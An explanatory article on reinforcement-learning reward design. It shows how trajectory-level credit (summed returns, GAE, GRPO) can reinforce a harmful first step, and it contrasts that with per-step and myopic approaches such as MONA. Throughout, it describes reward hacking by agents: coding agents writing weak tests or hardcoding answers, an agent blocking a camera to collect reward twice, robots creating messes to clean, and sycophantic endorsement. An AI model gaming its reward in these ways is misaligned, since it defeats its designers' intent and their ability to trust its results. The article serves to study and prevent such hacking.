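# Per-decision and trajectory-level reward: how adding up rewards can teach an agent harmful first steps

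## Steps, trajectories and the three choices in designing a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn high numerical scores, or rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, agents built on large language models that search the web, call software tools and write code. In most versions, the agent learns to maximise the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt at a task. An early action can therefore get credit for rewards that arrive much later, which is how the agent learns to plan ahead. This also creates a safety problem, because if a harmful first action raises the rewards that follow, training may make the agent more likely to take it even though the action itself scores poorly. Some researchers have proposed scoring every step as a remedy, but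 "per-step reward" can refer to several quite different designs.

### States, actions and returns

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook introduces the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot is always in some state, which in the simplest version is only its battery charge, high or low. It then takes an action, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring it one, or going back to its base to recharge. Each action brings a reward, a single number: 1 for every can, −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 for a trip to the charger. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities.

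A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in one attempt at a task. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Developers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that applies once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

One of the textbook's exercises uses five rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, the return is 12. With γ = 0.5, it is 2. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts and the return is −1; the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". The same rewards can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on how heavily later rewards are discounted.

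To compare actions by what follows them, the theory uses the action value Q(s, a), the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy picks the first action as well. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with chess. V scores a position for a player with fixed habits, Q scores the position together with the player's next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than playing by habit.

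The can-collecting robot shows how an action with a lower immediate reward can have a higher advantage. Suppose that searching with a high battery earns four cans on average and waiting earns one. The battery is low, two steps remain, and there is no discounting. The current policy waits or recharges with equal probability when the battery is low, and always searches when it is high. Recharging earns 0 now and 4 on the next step, so its action value is 4. Waiting earns 1 now and leaves the battery low, where the last step is worth 0.5 on average, so its action value is 1.5. The state value is the average of the two, 2.75, which gives recharging an advantage of +1.25 and waiting an advantage of −1.25.

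For an agent built on a language model, the state is usually the history so far: the instructions, the model's own earlier messages and the output of its tools. The definition of an action varies. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action when a model writes a single answer, and the complete response at each turn as an action when it works through a task with tools. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that introduces a training method of the same name, defines a step as ending at a reward or at a response from the environment that the agent can react to. By that definition, a page of reasoning followed by one tool call is a single step. Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent tasks, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents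 averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

An agent takes many steps and often gets only one score at the end, so the training procedure has to work out how much each step contributed. Marvin Minsky described this problem, called credit assignment, in 1961. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that debugs a code repository. A few turns settle the outcome, such as deciding whether the fault is in the parser or the optimizer. Many others hardly change the chance of success. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, for example, it matters little whether it runs the full test suite or only the failing test. The crudest procedure gives every step the same credit. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

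### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to the reward. A separate problem is that the reward may measure the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent earning a high reward through behaviour that the system's designer would reject if they understood it.

Rewarding progress toward a goal is one source of the mismatch. The textbook advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small error can cause this, using an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and after each visit to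 the goal it spends a very long time back in the common state. If the designer assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal, the agent maximizes its assigned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Its true reward there is −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Van Roy argues that the designer has treated a means as an end. He reports the same failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which players climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent whose reward came from human preferences between short clips of play climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

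Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacks by the number of steps they need. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action receives a high reward. For example, a chatbot might endorse a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly, or a coding agent might write the expected test answers directly into its program. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

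Their simplest multi-step case is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box, so an agent that plays as intended earns a reward of 1 only once. But the grid has a second box, and an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. Only the combination of these steps is a hack, because blocking the camera earns nothing by itself (every move has a reward of −0.01) and pushing a box into the hole is what the designer asked for.

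This is why multi-step hacks are hard to spot from any single action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the experiment, describes strategies whose steps are each innocuous but together produce an unintended result. An early step can also spoil the evaluation of later ones, as blocking the camera does. Whether a hack counts as multi-step depends on where steps end. If the environment let the agent submit the whole sequence as one action, with no reward or response in between, the same behaviour would be a single-step hack.

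### What "per-step reward" can mean

To reward an agent step by step, a developer has to make three separate choices: when to give scores, which later rewards to include in the update for a step, and whether a step's score may depend on what happened afterwards.

Timing is the most visible of these. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many methods for training language-model agents rely on rewards for the trajectory as a whole. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets up its problem in this way: the agent gets one reward when the interaction ends and nothing before. The alternative is a step score, a reward that the developer issues at each step. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, compare three arrangements:

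- a terminal reward, for the final answer only;
- a delayed reward, which merges the scores for intermediate turns with the final one and pays the total at the end;
- a per-turn reward, which pays each score at its own turn.

The delayed and per-turn arrangements are "return-equivalent", meaning that a given trajectory has the same return under both, so the same policies are best under both. An agent can still learn better under one than the other. Wei and colleagues trained a search agent on a two-turn question-answering task, and the average reward for an exactly correct answer on validation questions was 0.50 with per-turn scores and 0.33 with delayed ones. Timing may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions also computed credit differently. The per-turn version still included the scores of later turns in the credit for an earlier turn.

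The optimisation horizon is the number of steps ahead whose rewards can influence the update for the present step. Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL) maximises the return over the full trajectory. It trains on a trajectory-level reward, which credits a step with the return, including rewards earned later. A per-decision reward credits a step only with the reward for that step, as when γ = 0. Intermediate horizons are also possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes myopic training in general as training that makes no updates on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. Such a fixed cut-off is stricter than a discount. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead still counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, whereas a cut-off after three steps removes it altogether.

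The labels used in the literature can obscure the horizon of a reward. Pernot and Retault contrast "trajectory-level" methods, which give every turn the same number, with "turn-level" methods, which compute a separate advantage for each turn. That advantage is Q − V, the amount by which the action changed the expected return, which includes all later rewards. Both families therefore use trajectory-level reward in the sense just defined, and they differ in how finely they divide the credit. At the coarse end, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the final reward of a trajectory to every intermediate response in it.

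The last choice is what information to base a score on. An overseer, either a person or an automated judge, can assess an action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. When the developer uses this judgement as a reward for the action, Farquhar and colleagues call it approval. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credits each step with its own reward plus approval, but not with any later rewards.

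A step's score can also come from observed results. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, a method for labelling the steps of a mathematical solution. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Each step gets its own label, but that label summarizes outcomes, so Zhang treats models that score individual steps as a way of dividing up the final reward.

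With a short horizon, a developer can still choose where the score comes from. For example, they can exclude all later rewards from the update for a step but calculate that step's own score by running the task to its end. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in which a frozen model (one that training no longer changes) completed the task after the agent's step, and the result was used as the step's score. The table lists the main combinations.

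| Design | When scores arrive | Are later rewards added to a step's credit? | Can a score depend on later events? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final score credited to all steps | At the end | Yes | Yes | *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* |
| Step scores, summed | At each step | Yes | Either way | Per-turn rewards in Wei and colleagues |
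| Step scores kept apart, based on foresight | At each step | No | No | MONA, in Farquhar and colleagues |
| Step scores kept apart, based on observed outcomes | At each step | No | Yes | The frozen-model variant in Farquhar and colleagues |

People would ordinarily call every design "per-step reward" except the one with a single final score. Suppose the first step of a task is harmful and makes the later steps score better. Which choice decides whether training reinforces that first step: when the scores are given, which later rewards count in its update, or what information its score is based on?

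## When a harmful first step raises the total reward

When a harmful first step scores poorly but raises later scores, whether the agent learns to take it depends mainly on whether those later scores count in the update for that step. In an invented example, a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An automated judge scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The agent can write careful tests that cover unusual inputs, or weak tests that are valid but easy to pass.

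| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Weak tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The judge gives careful tests the higher score, so an agent that learns only from the first step's reward will learn to write them. But the summed reward (the return) is 0.4 higher for weak tests. Suppose the current policy writes each kind of test half the time. Weak tests then have an advantage of +0.2 and careful tests −0.2 when the advantage is computed from the return, but −0.05 and +0.05 when it is computed from the first reward alone. The two training signals push the policy in opposite directions, although the judge gives the same scores in both cases.

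Weak tests can raise the pass rate without making the program any better, because the same code could pass half of the careful tests and all of the weak ones. Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment where ordinary RL taught a language model to write tests that were correct but too simple.

Discounting helps only if it is severe. With a discount factor γ, weak tests return 0.8 + 1.0γ and careful tests return 0.9 + 0.5γ, so weak tests have the higher return whenever γ is above 0.2. Developers often choose values close to 1. For example, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained their agents with γ = 0.99 in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

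### The break-even condition

The same calculation works for tasks of any length. Suppose that a harmful first step earns p less than the harmless alternative, and that it raises each of the next n rewards by g. It increases the return when

g(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) > p

In the coding example, p is 0.1, g is 0.5 and n is 1, which gives the threshold of 0.2. If the gains are uncertain, g is the expected gain. If they vary from step to step, each gain is multiplied by its own discount before the gains are added up.

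The sum in brackets acts as a multiplier on g. For γ below 1 it equals γ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and it grows with the number of later rewards:

| Discount factor γ | 1 later reward | 9 later rewards | 99 later rewards | No end to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 8.6 | 62.4 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 | no limit |

This is a problem for a developer who tries to deter the harmful step with a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1, the step raises each later reward by 0.1, and γ is 0.99. In a task of 10 steps, the later gains are worth 0.86, so the penalty outweighs them. In a task of 100 steps, they are worth 6.24, so the harmful step raises the total reward despite the penalty. The penalty becomes too small once 11 rewards follow the first step. The agent tasks in Zhang's survey vary in length by about this much, so a penalty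 tuned on short tasks could fail on longer ones of the same kind.

If γ is below 1, a fixed penalty can work for tasks of any length. With γ = 0.99, that penalty is 99 times g, or 9.9 in this example. Without discounting, no fixed penalty is large enough for every task. A penalty also works only if the developer recognises the harmful step, which is often the difficult part.

If the harm does not affect the reward, p is zero and any gain is enough to make the harmful step raise the total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Suppose this lets it earn a reward of 1 after a delay of eight steps instead of ten. With γ = 0.99, the gain is only about 0.02, but no penalty offsets it.

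The condition applies to an instrumental harmful step, which causes later rewards to be higher. An incidental harmful step occurs in a high-scoring trajectory without changing the later rewards, so its g is zero. An agent that maximised the expected return exactly would have no reason to take an incidental harmful step unless the step itself earned a higher reward.

### How the value of later rewards moves back to the first action

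An agent does not have to compare whole trajectories to find a profitable first step. Reinforcement learning can work backwards from the end of a task, using a relation called the Bellman equation. For an agent that will act optimally from the next step on, it is

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. The value of an action is the sum of its own reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues write the ordinary RL objective with these same two terms, and delete the second to get the myopic objective.

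In the coding example, the calculation starts with the second step. The most reward the agent can earn there is 1.0 if the tests are weak and 0.5 if they are careful. With no discounting, each maximum is added to the reward for the first action, giving that action a total value of 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for weak tests and 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for careful ones.

In a longer task, the value moves back one step at a time. Value iteration is a method that applies the Bellman equation to every state in repeated passes, starting with all values at zero. Consider another invented task, with four steps. A harmful first action earns −0.1, the next two actions earn nothing, and the last earns 0.5, but only because of the harmful start. A harmless first action would lead to a return of zero. With γ = 0.9, the values change as follows:

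| Pass | Last step | Third step | Second step | Harmful first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.26 |

For the first three passes, the harmful action has a lower estimated value than the harmless one. On the fourth pass, the final reward reaches the harmful action and raises its value above the harmless one's. A developer who stopped after three passes would in effect limit the optimisation horizon to three steps, and the agent would choose the harmless action. The procedure doesn't represent harm separately, and it raises the value of the harmful action only because that action leads to a state with a higher value.

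Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration for the camera-blocking task from the previous section. Without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves, because each move subtracts 0.01 and the hack earns a second reward of 1. An agent learned to block the camera with a longer optimisation horizon, but not with a horizon of one step.

### Why good investments pass the same test

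Planning would be impossible if agents never accepted a loss now for a gain later. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen, losing 9 points of reward, to reach a checkmate that earns 100 three steps later. With γ = 0.99, the checkmate is worth about 97 at the time of the sacrifice, so the sacrifice raises the total reward for the same reason the weak tests do.

The can-collecting robot from the previous section also satisfies the condition. With two steps left and a low battery, recharging earns 1 less than waiting but raises the expected reward on the next step from 0.5 to 4, so recharging is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.29. A developer who set γ below 0.2 to discourage weak tests would also stop this robot from recharging, because a low discount factor reduces the influence of all later rewards, whether or not the designer approves of how the agent earns them.

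The total reward is not enough to tell whether a particular sacrifice is a good investment or a reward hack, because that depends on how the reward relates to what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer uses a simplified reward, or proxy, of 1 for each room, so cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) ranks above cleaning only the kitchen (1). This ranking is correct if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because the true totals are then 2.5 and 2. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the robot still receives the same rewards, but cleaning only the kitchen is better (3 versus 2.5).

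The scores in the coding example could also come from a sensible decision. Suppose the first step is to write a design document instead of tests, and an independent test suite scores the program. A shorter document earns 0.8 instead of 0.9 but leads to a program that passes every test instead of half of them. The totals are again 1.8 and 1.4, but this time the agent should choose the higher total, because the shorter document improves the program, whereas weak tests only make the program's score less informative.

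A human expert may not be able to tell which of these has happened. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a strange move that led to victory had to be a good one. When the reward is less exact, a strategy that nobody understands may be a real discovery, or it may have led to a situation where the reward is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on people to notice such a situation or work out which explanation is right.

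### Loops that earn reward repeatedly

Some harmful steps create an opportunity that the agent can use repeatedly. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may deliberately make more of them. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −0.2 for making a mess and 1 for cleaning it up on the next step, and γ is 0.99. One round is then worth −0.2 + 0.99 = 0.79. Each further round starts two steps after the previous one, so it is worth γ² times as much, and an endless series of rounds is worth 0.79/(1 − 0.99²), or about 39.7. A robot that cleaned the one mess already in the office and then stopped would earn 1.

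A fixed penalty works better here than against a single harmful step with many later gains, because it applies in every round. If the penalty for making a mess were more than 0.99, each round would reduce the total reward, no matter how many times the robot repeated the loop. But the reward system would have to detect that the robot made the mess. Limiting the reward for each cleaning would not remove the incentive to repeat the loop if each round still produced a net gain, and Amodei and colleagues note that a cap may have to apply to total reward rather than to the reward per step.

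Developers can also create a loop by accident when they add rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping is useful when the base reward, which defines the task, is so rare that the agent may never find it by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that their first reward function gave the agent a reward for progress towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

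Similar loops still occur when a language model writes the reward function. Wang and colleagues used one to design rewards for small grid worlds, including a task in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task in only about 5 per cent of attempts. Such a bonus discourages finishing, because the agent can't collect it after the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, collecting 0.02 on every step forever would be worth 2 in total, which is more than a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

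Giving the agent each bonus only once prevents this accumulation. But Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. For example, it could make a detour worthwhile.

Their system also checked for loops automatically by flagging a mean return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent. The check caught some clear failures, but it also seems to have raised false alarms. In a small comparison with three training runs per version, turning the check off raised success on another key-finding task from 71 to 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the warnings prompted unnecessary changes to a reward function that was already working. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few runs, but a high return early in training does not prove that an agent is hacking its reward.

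### Adding rewards without creating loops

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. Klassen explains the idea with a simple version of the bicycle problem. The states are four positions in a line, followed by a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. Riding straight from the far end to the goal therefore gives a total reward of 97.

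Suppose a designer adds 3 to the reward wherever a move towards the goal earned −1. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can increase its return without limit by repeating this and never finishing.

The remedy is to take the bonus away when the agent moves backward. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, that represents how promising it is. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The added reward for a move is the change in potential. A move forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as without the added reward.

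With discounting, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi) is the potential. To find its effect on the return, add up the discounted values of F along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts the same amount. The second also contains γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because every term in the middle cancels. Only the two ends remain:

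γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last term of the expression depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't affect it. The first term is zero if every state that ends the task has a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, the first term approaches zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the added rewards change every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

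*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking stays the same even if the potentials are incorrect, as long as the final states have a potential of zero. Poor potentials can still slow learning.

An agent can still earn added reward while looping. Suppose that a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99. An agent that stays there receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. If it stays forever, the discounted total of these rewards is 0.1/0.01 = 10. An agent that goes straight to a final state with potential zero receives the same 10 at once. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the general point that individual moves in a loop can have positive added rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

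The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell also has a converse. Among added rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, only potential-based ones are guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from those that just rescale the original reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any added reward into a potential-based one. Other researchers showed in 2022 that this method could change the best policy.

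### Why shaping leaves the original incentive in place

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so it also preserves any harmful preference in the base reward. Suppose the coding agent's developer tries to encourage careful tests by giving the state after them a potential of 0.6. All other states have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting.

| First step | Tests, with shaping | Program, with shaping | Total |
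|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Weak tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Careful tests now score almost twice as much as weak ones on the first step, but the bonus disappears on the second, so the totals don't change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as subtracting the added potential in the next transition. An agent that maximises the sum still writes weak tests. A permanent bonus of more than 0.4 for careful tests would reverse the ranking, but it would not be potential-based, and the developer would need some way to recognise careful tests.

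The cleaning robot has the same problem, because its base reward goes up with every mess it cleans. Shaping would leave its loop just as rewarding. The designer would have to change the task itself, for example by subtracting 1 from the reward for every new mess. Without discounting, the return would then be the number of messes at the start minus the number at the end, so making a mess and cleaning it up would add nothing. This still depends on counting messes accurately. Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

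Shaping can even move a harmful incentive from a later reward into the reward for the first step. Klassen notes that a good potential for a state is an estimate of the best return available from it, because this makes learning easier. For the coding agent, those values are 1.8 at the start, 0.5 after careful tests and 1.0 after weak tests. The shaped reward for the first step is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.4 for careful tests and 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.8 = 0 for weak ones. An agent that learned only from this first shaped reward would also choose weak tests, because the potential adds the program's expected score to the reward for the tests.

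## How a training update credits the first step

Value iteration finds the best first action by keeping a value for every state. An agent built on a language model can't do this because its state is a text of thousands of tokens that will probably never recur, so developers use policy-gradient methods instead. The agent attempts a task several times, and an update then changes the model's parameters to make some of the actions it took more likely and others less likely. Each action has a multiplier that sets the direction and size of its change. Whether the update makes a harmful first step more likely depends on which rewards go into that step's multiplier.

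### Weighting an action by the rewards around it

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the parameters θ in proportion to

Σₜ G ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and ∇log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The update multiplies this gradient by the return G, which is the same for every action in the trajectory.

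One parameter, θ, is enough to show the effect in the coding agent that can write weak or careful tests. The agent writes weak tests with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the split is even at θ = 0. There, ∇log π is +0.5 for weak tests and −0.5 for careful ones. A rollout, which is one attempt sampled for training, pushes θ up by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 if it has weak tests and down by 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it has careful ones. Each rollout makes its own first step more likely, but the push from weak tests is stronger, so θ rises by 0.1 per rollout on average.

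An action after the first can't change the rewards the agent has already collected. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives two formulas. One weights every action by the sum of all rewards, and the other counts only the rewards from that action onwards, called the reward-to-go. Both produce the same update on average, but the second is less noisy. The two are identical for the first step, where the reward-to-go is the whole return. Switching to the reward-to-go removes only past rewards, so it leaves the incentive to write weak tests, which comes from a later reward.

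Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise further. A baseline b is a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show why it leaves the average update unchanged:

E[b ∇log π(a | s)] = b Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The actions' probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. A multiplier that is the same for every action therefore cancels out. The usual baseline is the state value V(s), which turns the multiplier into an estimate of the advantage. The table shows how each multiplier for the first step affects θ.

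| Multiplier for the first step | Push from a weak-test rollout | Push from a careful-test rollout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Return minus a baseline of 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| First reward only | +0.4 | −0.45 | −0.025 |
| First reward minus a baseline of 0.85 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

With a baseline, both kinds of rollout push θ in the same direction by the same amount, so a small sample gives a reliable estimate of the average push. That average changes sign only when the multiplier leaves out the later reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six multipliers that lead to the same expected gradient, from the total reward to the advantage. All six include the rewards that follow the action, either observed or forecast.

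### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

The true state value is unknown, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Schulman and colleagues introduced generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to control how much an update relies on the critic. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward for one step plus the change in the critic's forecast:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

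GAE then adds up the errors from the present step onwards, shrinking them by a further factor λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the forecasts in the middle cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping, and the result is the observed return minus V(sₜ). This estimate is noisy, but an inaccurate critic does not bias the update. With λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the estimate is much less noisy but is biased if the critic is wrong.

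Even when λ is zero, the update accounts for later rewards, because the formula includes the critic's forecast of them as well as the immediate reward. With no discounting, the coding agent's state value is 1.6 at the start and 1.0 after weak tests, so the first error for weak tests is 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.6 = +0.2, the same advantage as the full return gives.

The choice of λ matters more while the critic is still learning. If the critic starts by forecasting zero everywhere, the estimate is 0.8 + λ for weak tests and 0.9 + 0.5λ for careful ones, so a λ below 0.2 would favour careful tests. This would last only until the critic learned that programs score better after weak tests. By contrast, as Schulman and colleagues explain, a discount factor γ below 1 changes the multiplier even if the critic is perfect. It roughly removes effects that arrive much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action,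 which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

### GRPO: one score for every token

Training a critic alongside a large language model is expensive. Mishra and colleagues put the cost at double the memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids it by comparing several attempts at the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the standard version, the policy produces a group of rollouts, and rollout i receives the advantage

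Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R is the list of the group's returns and std is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same number.

Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO from REINFORCE in two moves. First, if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the reward-to-go is the same at every token. Second, the group's mean return replaces the critic's estimate of the value at the start. A decisive token and a filler word in the same rollout therefore get the same credit.

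Suppose the coding agent produces a group of four rollouts, two with weak tests and two with careful ones. The returns are 1.8, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first rewards alone have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| First step | Advantage from the return | Advantage from the first reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | (1.8 − 1.6)/0.2 = +1 | (0.8 − 0.85)/0.05 = −1 |
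| Careful tests | (1.4 − 1.6)/0.2 = −1 | (0.9 − 0.85)/0.05 = +1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gain from the advantages. If weak tests raised the return by 0.004 instead of 0.4, the advantages in the first column would still be +1 and −1. The division also gives larger advantages to rare successes. If only one rollout in a group of eight had weak tests, its advantage would be about +2.6, and each of the others would get about −0.4. If no rollout had weak tests, all eight advantages would be zero. GRPO therefore can't reinforce a harmful first step that the agent never tries, but it strongly reinforces one that the agent tries occasionally and that raises the return.

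The program in a weak-test rollout also gets +1, even if its code is identical to the code in a careful-test rollout. Mishra and colleagues calculate the error this causes at each turn, which arises because GRPO keeps comparing the total reward with the value at the start. The error depends only on what happened before that turn, so it acts as a baseline. By the results of Schulman and colleagues, it makes single updates noisier without shifting their average, although Mishra and colleagues call it a bias that grows over the turns of a long task. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) also treats the problem as noise, describing trajectory-level credit as a high-variance estimate of what each token contributed.

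### How common whole-rollout credit is in 2026

*Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls group-based methods such as GRPO the predominant way to train language models on rewards that a program can check. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes standard GRPO as using a single advantage for all tokens. One practical reason AI laboratories score whole trajectories, according to Jang, is that whether an answer is helpful or code passes its tests depends on the complete output. Scores for individual tokens are hard to produce and often wrong.

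The practice extends to large coding agents. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a family of NVIDIA models, describes training software agents on the entire problem-solving trajectory, with 16 problems per batch and 64 rollouts per problem. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports training models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Its method grades the rollouts that pass the tests and shifts credit towards the better ones, so it still rewards or penalises whole trajectories.

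Some developers deliberately share credit across steps. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in several rounds, starting each new round from a summary of the previous work. They gave every round the same advantage because a good first summary helps later rounds succeed even though it doesn't contain the answer. Weak tests would be rewarded for the same reason, since they also help the next step succeed and the update contains no information about how they do so.

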